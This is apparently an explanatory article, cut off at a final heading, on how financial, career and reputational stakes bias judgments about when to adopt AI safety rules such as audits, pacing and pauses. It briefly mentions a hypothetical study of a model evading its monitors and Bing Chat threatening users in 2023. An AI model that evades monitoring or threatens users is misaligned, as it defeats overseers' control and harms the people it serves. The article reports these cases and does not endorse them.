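# Motivated reasoning and self-interest in judgments about when to adopt AI safety policies

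## What a judgment about policy timing involves

A timing judgment is a view on whether a policy should take effect now, at a later date, or once a stated condition is met. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and most timing judgments in the field concern rules for frontier AI companies, the few firms that develop the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Many people who argue about these rules agree that a particular rule is a good idea but disagree about whether to adopt it now.

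Many people who judge when to adopt AI safety policies have a stake in the answer. They gain or lose something, such as money, career, standing or group membership, depending on which answer others accept. An engineer who owns company shares has a stake, and so does a researcher whose grants depend on others believing the danger is close. Legislators and journalists still have to rely on such people, because few others know the technology well. How much a stake should count against a judgment depends on what the person is judging and how the stake could have influenced the answer.

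### The policies in dispute

Most of the argument is about four policies. The mildest requires a company to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework, which describes how it looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them. With an independent audit, an outsider also checks whether the company follows its framework. Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI models without stopping development. A pause stops the development of more capable models, either temporarily or until a condition is met.

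Three American states have enacted the mildest policy. California was the first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes only cases where the model does so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack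 or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, repeat that definition almost word for word, but their dates and deadlines differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, describes two signings of the New York law, separated by negotiations between the governor and legislature. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes the Illinois law as the first state AI law to require independent audits.

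| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for most provisions; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

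The auditors confirm only that a company complies with its own published standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with lax standards could pass.

At the federal level there are only proposals. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Senator Cantwell has her own framework. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an assessment for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

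At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed pacing to Congress as one of five principles for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Connor Martin, a fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, sees a kind of fatalism behind that position. He says people in the industry assume that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented, so they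 consider an indefinite pause impractical and a slight slowdown the best available option.

### Why "when" is harder than "whether"

Audit requirements show how much judgments about timing can differ even for the same policy. An earlier version of the California bill required audits starting in 2030, but its backers removed that requirement and several other provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois chose 2028, and New York's law doesn't require audits. All three legislatures were dealing with the same few companies and the same definition of catastrophe, and they acted within about ten months of one another.

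Deciding whether audits are worth having requires only weighing their benefits against their burdens. To choose a date, policymakers must also forecast when models will be able to do the harm in question and estimate how long the policy will take to build, because a law has no effect until there are people able to carry it out. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the audits' 2028 start date gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure they need.

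The right time to adopt a safety policy depends partly on how long the safeguard takes to build, which is easy to forget. People often argue for waiting because the danger is still far off. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, replies that adequate safety mechanisms might take even longer to develop than the dangerous systems themselves. If the danger is ten years away and the safeguard takes twelve years to build, work should have started two years ago, so a person can be right about the ten years and still be wrong to recommend waiting.

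Judging when to adopt a rule also involves weighing the harms of acting too early against those of acting too late. A rule that comes too early may burden companies that pose no danger, or fit only the models of its day. California's legislators responded to both concerns by exempting smaller companies behind the frontier and telling the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. Slowing development also delays whatever good the technology would have done. Amodei (2026), who argues for a slowdown, acknowledges this harm in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by mentioning a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A rule that comes too late risks the deaths and damage it was meant to prevent, which no later amendment can undo. The harms of acting early and late differ in size and in who bears them, and people who agree on every fact may still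 weigh them differently.

The last consideration is the value of waiting. Delay is useful if it brings information that would change the decision while there is still time to act. That information often depends on a policy. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish summaries of the incidents that companies report to it. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. So a person who wants more evidence before backing stronger rules has a reason to want reporting rules early. California's SB 53 also contains a conditional judgment about timing. The legislature found that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that additional legislation "may be needed at that time", but it didn't name a measurement that would show when that time had come.

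Two people can therefore agree on when the danger arrives and differ by years on when the policy should start, or agree that it should start now for incompatible reasons. Putting numbers on each part of the judgment exposes such disagreements, but experience does little to settle them. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who says in 2026 that audits can wait until 2030 gets no feedback for years, and the outcome may be hard to interpret. If no disaster has happened, the rule may have been unnecessary, other precautions may have worked, or everyone may have been lucky. If one has happened, an earlier audit might not have caught the problem. Errors that nobody can identify rarely get corrected, which leaves plenty of room for wishes, habits and loyalties to shape the answer.

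### Five routes to "not yet"

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company owns shares in it worth several years of her salary. A journalist asks her whether Congress should impose pacing, and she says, "Not yet." At least five different processes could have produced that answer, though a suspicious reader will assume she gave it because it suits her financial interests.

She may have fallen into motivated reasoning, which is sincere reasoning that drifts towards a conclusion because the reasoner wants it to be true. She believes what she tells the journalist, but when a study reports that a model evaded its monitors, she hunts for flaws in the test and finds some. She accepts a reassuring study after a quick read. To detect this, one could show her two studies with the same method and opposite results, and see whether she faults the method only when the result is unwelcome. One could also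 see whether her view changes when her financial stake changes but the evidence does not. If she lost her shares in a divorce and moved to "now" within a few months, that would suggest the shares had influenced her judgment. A voluntary sale would be much weaker evidence, since she might have sold because she had already changed her mind.

Attribute substitution is answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the swap. Psychologists have produced it in experiments, and it can happen even when a person has no wish for a particular answer. Suppose an engineer has spent the week fixing a model's mistakes. Asked when pacing should start, she considers whether that model seems dangerous today and reports the result as a view on policy. Her job affects her answer only by determining which easy question comes to mind first. The remedy is to change a fact that should matter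 to the policy question. Someone could tell her that the machinery for pacing would take three years to set up, not the three months she had assumed. If she still says "not yet" and can't explain why the extra time is irrelevant, she was probably answering a different question.

The engineer's "not yet" may be a strategic statement, meaning that she says what serves her interest while privately believing something else. She might think pacing should have begun last spring but say "not yet" because her manager could read her answer in the newspaper. It would be evidence of this if she said "not yet" on the record but "now" in an anonymous survey or in messages to friends. All three state laws forbid a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This distinction is close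 to the one between a strategic statement and an honest mistake. The laws would seldom apply to the engineer's statement, because the duty falls on the developer and "not yet" is an opinion about policy.

An AI company employee who says it is too early to adopt a safety policy may have held that view long before she owned shares in the company. Her case would then reflect a selection effect, a link between position and opinion that arises because people with that opinion chose, or were chosen for, the position. People who believed the danger was close may have turned the job down, or taken it and resigned. The company's press office may also have put her forward for an interview because it knew what she would say. A blog post from her student days expressing the same view would show that the shares did not create it. A survey of new recruits on their first day, repeated with the same people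 three years later, would show how much of the company's common opinion employees already held when they joined.

The remaining, innocent explanation is that she knows more. She has seen test results for unreleased models, and she knows which alarming behaviours her colleagues fixed in an afternoon. If that is why she says "not yet", an outsider with no stake who saw the same material should move towards her view. The Illinois audits provide for a similar outside review, though on a different question. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. However, insiders can know a great deal about AI without knowing what matters for safety. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who pronounce on safety to a cement expert asked where a building's emergency exits should go.

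Several of these processes can easily affect the same person. The engineer may have joined because she thought the danger was distant, learned a great deal that outsiders don't know, and interpreted each new study a little too favourably ever since. The processes also affect safety researchers who say "now" and whose funding would shrink if the danger receded. Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, applies the idea mainly to sceptics. He says they could lose their careers, reputation, funding, prestige and stock options. His case rests on analogy and treats two of the processes as one. Oil companies that dismissed the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better" were making strategic statements. Upton Sinclair's remark, which Yampolskiy quotes a few lines later, describes motivated reasoning, since it is about a man who cannot understand something because his salary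 depends on not understanding it. The difference matters in survey design because anonymity may lead people to reveal a view they are hiding, but it won't change the answers of people who have deceived themselves.

### What a stake cannot show

Even if the observations showed that the engineer says "not yet" only because of motivated reasoning about her shares, pacing might still be premature. That depends on the danger, the build time, the drawbacks on each side and the value of waiting, none of which her shares affect. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. Tobacco companies, another of Yampolskiy's examples, had a strong motive to call cigarettes safe, but medical evidence, not that motive, showed that they were unsafe. Disinterest does not establish a claim either, since people with nothing to gain can still be wrong.

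A person's stake in a policy matters only for deciding how far to rely on their word. If an engineer with shares in an AI company says "not yet" because nobody can measure capability gains well enough to enforce a limit, other people can check that reason without considering her shares. If she says only "not yet", listeners have to rely on her word, so it matters what reasons she might have for saying it regardless of the facts.

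A legislator's adviser, a journalist or an expert who doubts their own view could assess a judgment about policy timing in steps. The first is to specify the policy and the date, so that everyone answers the same question. The next is to find out what the person making the judgment stands to gain or lose, first in money and career, then in standing with their group. Their answer can then be compared with those of experts in different positions, and with how accurate similar forecasts turned out to be. If the experts can be reached again, they could be asked in a way that reduces the influence of their position. The last step is to decide how much the answer should change one's own view. The calls to slow down that the heads of the leading AI companies made in September 2026 are a hard test of this method, because the speakers had fortunes that depended on the speed they were asking to reduce.

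## Stating the timing question and noticing when another question is answered

### Four things to write down

People who say "It's too early to regulate AI" and people who say "we must slow AI down before it's too late" may have different policies, dates and dangers in mind, even though they sound as if they are giving opposite answers to the same question. Before weighing anyone's judgment, it helps to write down the policy, the date or condition that starts it, the alternative, and the outcome that matters.

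When people state a timing question, they most often leave out the alternative. To judge the timing of audits in 2027, someone has to compare them with the same audits in 2028 rather than with having no audits. People also need to state the outcome, because one person may be considering the effect on lives and another the effect on the American lead over China.

Few public statements supply all four. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes close in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a reply to Amodei's pacing proposal. Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about an international slowdown. If negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, Lifland thinks development should resume, as slowly as it can without losing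 to China. The intended outcome is to make the risk "very small", which Lifland thinks will take many years of slowdown. "As soon as possible" isn't a date, and somebody would have to decide when negotiations had failed, but the statement is specific enough for a critic to say which part is wrong.

### A small model of waiting a year

With the four parts on paper, a little arithmetic shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose the choice is between adopting a policy now and adopting the same policy a year from now. The gain from adopting it a year earlier is

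h × r × H − C − V

Here h is the chance that the danger strikes during that year, r is the share of the harm that the policy would prevent, and H is the size of the harm. C is the policy's yearly cost, including any benefits of AI that it delays. V is the value of what we would learn from waiting a year, such as that a cheaper policy would work as well. Acting now is better if the result is positive, and waiting is better if it is negative.

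In an invented case, the harm is 100 times the policy's yearly cost, so H = 100 and C = 1. The policy would prevent 40% of the harm (r = 0.4), and what would be learned by waiting is worth half the policy's yearly cost (V = 0.5). If the yearly chance of the danger is 5%, the gain from starting now is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so the policy should start now. If the chance is 2%, the gain is 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so it should start later. Starting now is better when the yearly chance is above 3.75%, and waiting is better when it is below that.

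Few people can tell a yearly chance of 5% from one of 3%, and the other inputs are just as hard to pin down. Starting from the case where acting now is right, a change in any one of them can reverse the verdict:

| Input | Value in the example | "Wait" becomes right when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the danger (h) | 5% | below 3.75% |
| Share of harm prevented (r) | 0.4 | below 0.3 |
| Size of the harm (H) | 100 | below 75 |
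| Yearly cost (C) | 1 | above 1.5 |
| Value of waiting (V) | 0.5 | above 1 |

Motivated reasoning can change a recommendation without producing an absurd belief, because smaller errors are enough if they all lean the same way. An engineer with company shares might put the danger at 4.5% instead of 5%, the share prevented at 0.35 instead of 0.4, and the cost at 1.1 instead of 1. Each estimate would seem reasonable, but together they change the result from +0.5 to −0.025. A safety researcher whose funding depends on alarm could adjust the same numbers in the other direction and turn a "wait" into a "now". This is most worrying near the break-even point. If the yearly chance were 30%, the same small errors wouldn't change the recommendation.

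People also disagree about V, which anyone who says "let's wait for more evidence" takes for granted. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% and argues that the answers that matter most will arrive too late to use. Someone who accepts that the answers will arrive too late should set V close to zero, even if they reject the 50% estimate. In the example, that lowers the break-even chance from 3.75% to 2.5%.

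### Policies that take years to build

In the model so far, a policy works from the day a legislature adopts it. But if a policy takes three years to build, the choice between adopting it now or in a year is a choice between having it work in three years or in four, so h should be the chance of the danger three years from now.

Suppose the yearly chance is 1% this year, 2% next year, 3% the year after and 5% from then on. Someone who looks only at this year's 1% calculates a gain of −1.1 and recommends waiting. The correct figure is 5%, which gives a gain of +0.5, so building should begin now. If the legislature waits until the danger has visibly passed 3.75%, the policy will arrive three years after it was first worth having. Starting to build also gives up less of V than the full policy would, because legislators can still cancel the project if the news is good and lose only what they have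 spent.

A long build time can also count against a policy. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests that without a slowdown, the median arrival date for AI that outperforms people at everything could be early 2028. He concludes that campaigners without technical skills should work on measures that could produce results within six to twelve months, such as persuading AI companies to slow down or seeking a California law. If he is right about the date, a rule that takes three years to build has an r of nearly zero for this danger. Someone who expects the same danger in 2040 could reasonably start on that rule now.

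### Answering an easier question

None of these five numbers comes readily to mind, which makes attribute substitution likely. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who named the process in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), proposed that people instead judge a related quality that comes to mind more easily. People don't notice the swap, so asking them whether they made one is of little use.

Kahneman and Frederick give the example of an experiment that Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz published in 1988. The researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the question about happiness came first, the two answers were almost unrelated. When the question about dates came first, the correlation rose to 0.66, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Kahneman and Frederick suggest that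 the question about dates reminded students of how they felt about their love lives, and that they used that feeling to answer the question about happiness.

The effect hasn't held up well. In 1991, Schwarz, Strack and Hans-Peter Mai reported a similar pattern using satisfaction with a relationship instead of the number of dates. The correlation with life satisfaction rose from 0.32 to 0.67 when the relationship question came first. *Many Labs 2* (2018), a large project in which Richard Klein and colleagues retested 28 published findings with new participants, repeated the 1991 study and found no such rise. If anything, asking the relationship question first slightly weakened the correlation.

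Other evidence for substitution is stronger. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. In one version, 85% judged that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was. Researchers have reproduced the error many times, though it becomes less common when they ask how many out of 100 such women fit each description.

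It is an inference that people do the same when they judge the timing of AI policy. Nobody appears to have tested it directly, and a question about Linda has a provably wrong answer while "should audits start in 2027?" does not. The inference is reasonable because the timing question is hard, gives little feedback and sits beside several easier questions on which most people already have feelings. Four of these seem especially likely to take its place:

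| The question a person may be answering | A sign of the swap |
|---|---|
| Would this prove me right? | They defend what they said in 2023 when asked what the policy would do in 2027. |
| Who would be in charge? | Their preferred date changes when a different agency or party would enforce the same rule. |
| Do I like its supporters? | They approve of a description without names, then object on learning who wrote the bill. |
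| Is it respectable to say so? | They cite what serious people think and give a different date in private. |

For someone who refused to sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, supporting a pause now could feel like admitting a mistake, even though the danger, the available safeguards and the downsides of a pause may all have changed since. Someone who did sign is tempted to support each new pause proposal because it looks like a vindication.

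Someone who shows these signs may still have a relevant point, because an easier question sometimes bears on the timing question. A competent agency would prevent more harm than an incompetent one, so who is in charge can properly change r. If a bill's supporters have a record of writing rules that cost far more than they promised, that would change C. A useful follow-up is to ask which of the model's inputs has changed, and by roughly how much. "I don't trust that agency to hire enough engineers, so I'd halve what the rule prevents" answers the timing question, while "I just don't want those people running it" probably answers another one. If someone gives a different date in private than in public, the public statement may also be strategic.

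### "Not yet, the evidence is thin"

SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, set off a large public argument in California about timing. Several of the state's members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. In his veto message, Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the members and Newsom, and places them in a wider group that wants strong evidence before governments commit to strong rules.

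The members of that group hold different positions. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly capable AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate against. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep the existing rules until researchers understand how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, which leaves room for milder rules.

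In the model's terms, "the evidence is thin" could mean that h is small, that nobody knows h, or that waiting would soon reveal it. A lack of evidence that models have caused mass casualties is weak evidence by itself about whether next year's models could. Being unable to estimate h is not a reason to wait either, because anyone who recommends waiting in the invented example is acting as if h were below 3.75%, whether or not they name a number. The third claim is the strongest, but its supporters need to say what evidence they expect and when.

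Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and have reasons not to publish it. When Microsoft released its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, it threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them, so outside researchers could learn little from the episode. Other evidence is missing because the harm is hard to study in a laboratory or has never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

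They conclude that the first rules should be ones that produce evidence. In the model, V is a loss from acting early on the assumption that we learn by waiting, but with a reporting rule we learn by acting early. Suppose such a rule costs 0.2 a year and directly prevents only 2% of the harm, but the reports are worth 0.5. At a yearly danger of 2%, where the stronger policy should wait, the net gain from the reporting rule is 0.04 − 0.2 + 0.5 = +0.34.

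The reply works less well as a defence of all of SB 1047. The bill would have required incident reports and audits, which produce evidence. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These last two requirements would have done more to restrict companies than to produce evidence. A person could consistently have opposed them as premature while supporting the reporting duties, and SB 53 is close to that position.

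Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of motives. They set a line from the congressional letter beside statements by a doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965 and a writer who opposed climate action in 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart. But the medical case against cigarettes was already strong in 1965, while in 2024 the case that AI models could cause mass deaths rested largely on forecasts, so the same wording could be evasive about tobacco and fair about AI. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. It should have disclosed them, but they don't refute its argument.

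One way to check for substitution is to ask a person who says "not yet" what finding would change their mind and how anyone would obtain it without the policy. Someone who was weighing the value of waiting will usually have an answer, while someone who was answering "has AI killed many people so far?" may find that only a catastrophe would convince them.

### Whose welfare counts

People who agree completely on the evidence can still disagree by decades about timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) analyzes when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, an approach he calls person-affecting.

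He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. If the risk of failure is x, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97%.

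He then allows for waiting. Each year of delay lets safety research reduce the risk of a failed launch by a fixed percentage, but each year about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. The best date comes when another year of safety research would save no more expected life than those deaths would cost. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

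| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

With a 20% chance that AI kills everyone, and safety research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

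*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk of a launch against the risk that humanity dies out from some other cause first. It leaves out ordinary deaths, because humanity survives them. In Binder's example, the launch risk falls 10% a year and the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year. On those figures, humanity should wait until the launch risk is down to about 1%, which takes about 28 years from a starting point of 20%. The danger and the speed of safety research are the same as in Bostrom's eight-month case, and nearly all of the difference comes from whose welfare counts.

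Bostrom is open about this choice. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work, cites his own earlier finding that very long delays can be best for them, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also shows that interests differ among people alive today. The old and the sick gain from an early launch because, unlike the young and healthy, they can't wait for a safer one. Anyone judging when to launch therefore has a personal stake that depends on their age and health, even if they have never owned shares in an AI company. Binder likewise expects people who care mostly about their own survival to accept more risk than is best for humanity.

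In a discussion of the paper, headed *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"*, one critic rejects the exercise. The critic points out that with a starting risk of 50% and safety improving 5% a year, the best launch date comes when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. The critic compares this to killing a large part of humanity so that the rest can prosper. This is an objection to the choice of outcome, so better estimates of the risk wouldn't answer it.

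Bostrom says whose interests he is counting, so he isn't substituting one question for another. A reader who quotes "about eight months" as the best date for humanity would be making that substitution. It is also easy to make in conversation, such as when someone asks what Congress should do and a 70-year-old investor thinks of the medicine that might arrive in time.

### If a pause never ended

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people around her worry far too much about over-regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a short post from November, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She senses that people in her circles see concern about over-regulation as the "sophisticated and worldly position". If so, some of those who share the concern may be answering the question about respectability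 instead of the one about timing, though her impression is the only evidence she gives.

Her argument is, in effect, that H is very large. If the harm is 10,000 times the policy's yearly cost instead of 100 times, with the other inputs unchanged, the break-even chance falls from 3.75% a year to about one in 2,700. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously at all would then act now. But the argument depends on C staying small, and opponents of a pause deny that it would.

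Some writers fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that AI's current pace depends on heavy investment. Investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably cause a long slump, and restarting would be hard. Bostrom lists a permanent ban among the ways a pause could go wrong. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge, and later their successors, might prefer to delay a little longer.

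Some supporters of a pause do want it to last. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a family of plans for a global pause of decades, some of which include steps to "fortify" the pause so that it can continue indefinitely. Grace thinks development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She says people aren't going to forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe.

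On the evidence so far, Grace has a stronger case than wolajacy on whether a delay would be permanent. Lost investment would explain a long delay, but wolajacy accepts that computer chips would keep improving, and a later generation could start again more cheaply. Bostrom's worry is harder to dismiss because a sufficiently powerful body could keep postponing AI even if people stayed interested in it. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases and is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international authority.

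The model can represent this disagreement by subtracting one more term, q × L, where q is the extra chance of a permanent ban that comes from starting a year earlier and L is the loss if that happens. Suppose L and H are both 10,000, the yearly danger is 5%, and the policy prevents 40% of the harm. The yearly cost and the value of waiting then hardly matter, and acting now is right only if q is below about 2%. Neither Grace nor wolajacy gives a figure for q, and it surely differs between kinds of pause. If a leading company pauses to use its lead for safety work, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced worldwide ban has no such limit, so anyone who says "pause now" or "never pause" needs to say which kind of pause they mean.

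## Identifying money, career and reputation stakes and their effect on sincere judgment

Once the timing question is written down, the next step is to identify what each person judging it stands to gain or lose. People tend to do this only for their opponents. A supporter of pacing notices an engineer's shares but overlooks the grant that pays a safety researcher's salary, and a critic of pacing does the reverse.

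### An inventory of stakes

In this table, "sooner" means that the person would benefit if a policy took effect early, and "later" that they would benefit from delay.

| Stake | Who has it | Which way it pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Shares and stock options in a frontier AI company | Its leaders and many of its staff | Later for rules that slow growth; sooner for rules that burden rivals more |
| Market position | Companies behind the frontier | Later for rules with high fixed costs; sooner for limits that bind only the leaders |
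| Freedom to release open models, which anyone can download and run | The companies and researchers who make them | Later, especially if developers must answer for what users do |
| Returns on a fund | Investors in AI companies | Usually later; sooner if the rule shields a company they own |
| Research money and computing power from AI companies | Academics | Usually later |
| Grants, jobs and standing that grow with public concern | Safety researchers and nonprofits | Sooner |
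| Fees for audits, tests and legal advice | Auditors, evaluators and law firms | Sooner |
| Powers, budgets and blame | Officials and legislators | Unclear |
| A public record | Commentators and forecasters | Towards whatever date they have already defended |

These are incentives, and many people hold opinions that go against their own. The entry for officials is unclear because a new law may give an agency more staff and money, while voters may blame a legislator either for a disaster or for jobs that moved abroad.

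Some stakes are easy to miss. Yampolskiy reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led senior researchers to contact its writers, because they worried that it might affect research funding. He also quotes Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, as suggesting that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, because a machine could surpass them at the work they are proud of. Some people may reject the idea of superintelligence for that reason, even if it is true.

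The same financial stake can give someone a reason to want one safety policy sooner and another later. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs every company $200 million a year. That is 2% of the market leader's $10 billion profit but 40% of a smaller rival's $500 million. If the rival leaves the market and the leader picks up $250 million of its profit, the leader ends up $50 million better off, so its shareholders have a reason to want audits soon. If pacing would cost the leader $1 billion, the same shareholders have a reason to want pacing later. They might want it sooner if a competitor were about to overtake the company and pacing would prevent that.

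Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. California reduced this risk by exempting smaller companies from its heaviest requirements. Whether someone stands to gain or lose from a rule therefore depends on the rule's text, and we can't infer it from their job title alone.

It also matters whether a person gains from the policy or from what they say about it. Suppose the engineer's shares are worth $1 million and pacing would cut their value by 20%, or $200,000. If her interview changes the chance of a pacing law by one in 100,000, saying "not yet" protects an expected $2 of that value. If saying "now" carries a 10% risk of losing a promotion worth $20,000, saying "not yet" also protects an expected $2,000. Someone with little influence who speaks strategically should therefore care more about the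 boss's reaction than about the share price. A chief executive whom senators consult has reason to care about both.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to motivated reasoning. The $200,000 may make the engineer want pacing to be unnecessary even if nothing she says will affect the decision, and that wish is enough to influence how she thinks.

### How a wish affects reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, is the standard account. Kunda argues that people who want to be accurate use the facts and rules of reasoning that seem most appropriate to the problem, while people who want a particular conclusion use those most likely to produce it. The latter don't notice that they are searching their memories selectively, because the facts they recall are true. For example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more of their past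 successes than their failures, and then construct a theory about why their personality suits academic work.

According to Kunda, people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". In her account, they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they manage it.

This limit explains why a stake affects judgment more on some questions than on others. An engineer who watches a model write working code every day can't persuade herself that it can't program, but she can easily persuade herself that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 3% instead of 5%. She remembers the safeguard that worked last month and the alarming forecast that proved wrong, while a safety researcher remembers a safeguard that failed and a forecast that came true early. Both may be remembering accurately. Most of the inputs to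 a timing judgment, such as the share of harm a policy would prevent or the value of waiting, are uncertain enough for a stake to influence them in this way.

Wanting to be accurate reduces bias only under some conditions. Kunda reviews experiments in which people thought harder, and showed less of several common biases, when they expected to justify their judgments to others. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this worked only if people were told before they saw the evidence, not afterwards, just before they answered. Effort also helps only people who have a better method available and recognize it as better. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details. An AI expert who is invited to testify to a legislature has usually already spent years taking in the evidence, so the prospect of hard questions may come too late to change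 how they interpret it.

### Experiments on unwelcome news

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. In an experiment described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they gave people a saliva test that was supposedly for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person wet a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. They told some people that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed colour.

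People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news took longer to accept the result and retested themselves more often. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more things in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

In another of the experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. They could stop whenever they reached a conclusion. Decision Science News reports that those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept looking for something favorable.

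The bias here affects when someone stops looking, as it does when the engineer looks for flaws only in alarming studies. The flaws she finds may all be real, and her criticisms can be useful to other people, but they should remember that she hasn't searched the reassuring studies as hard.

### Experiments that assigned a side at random

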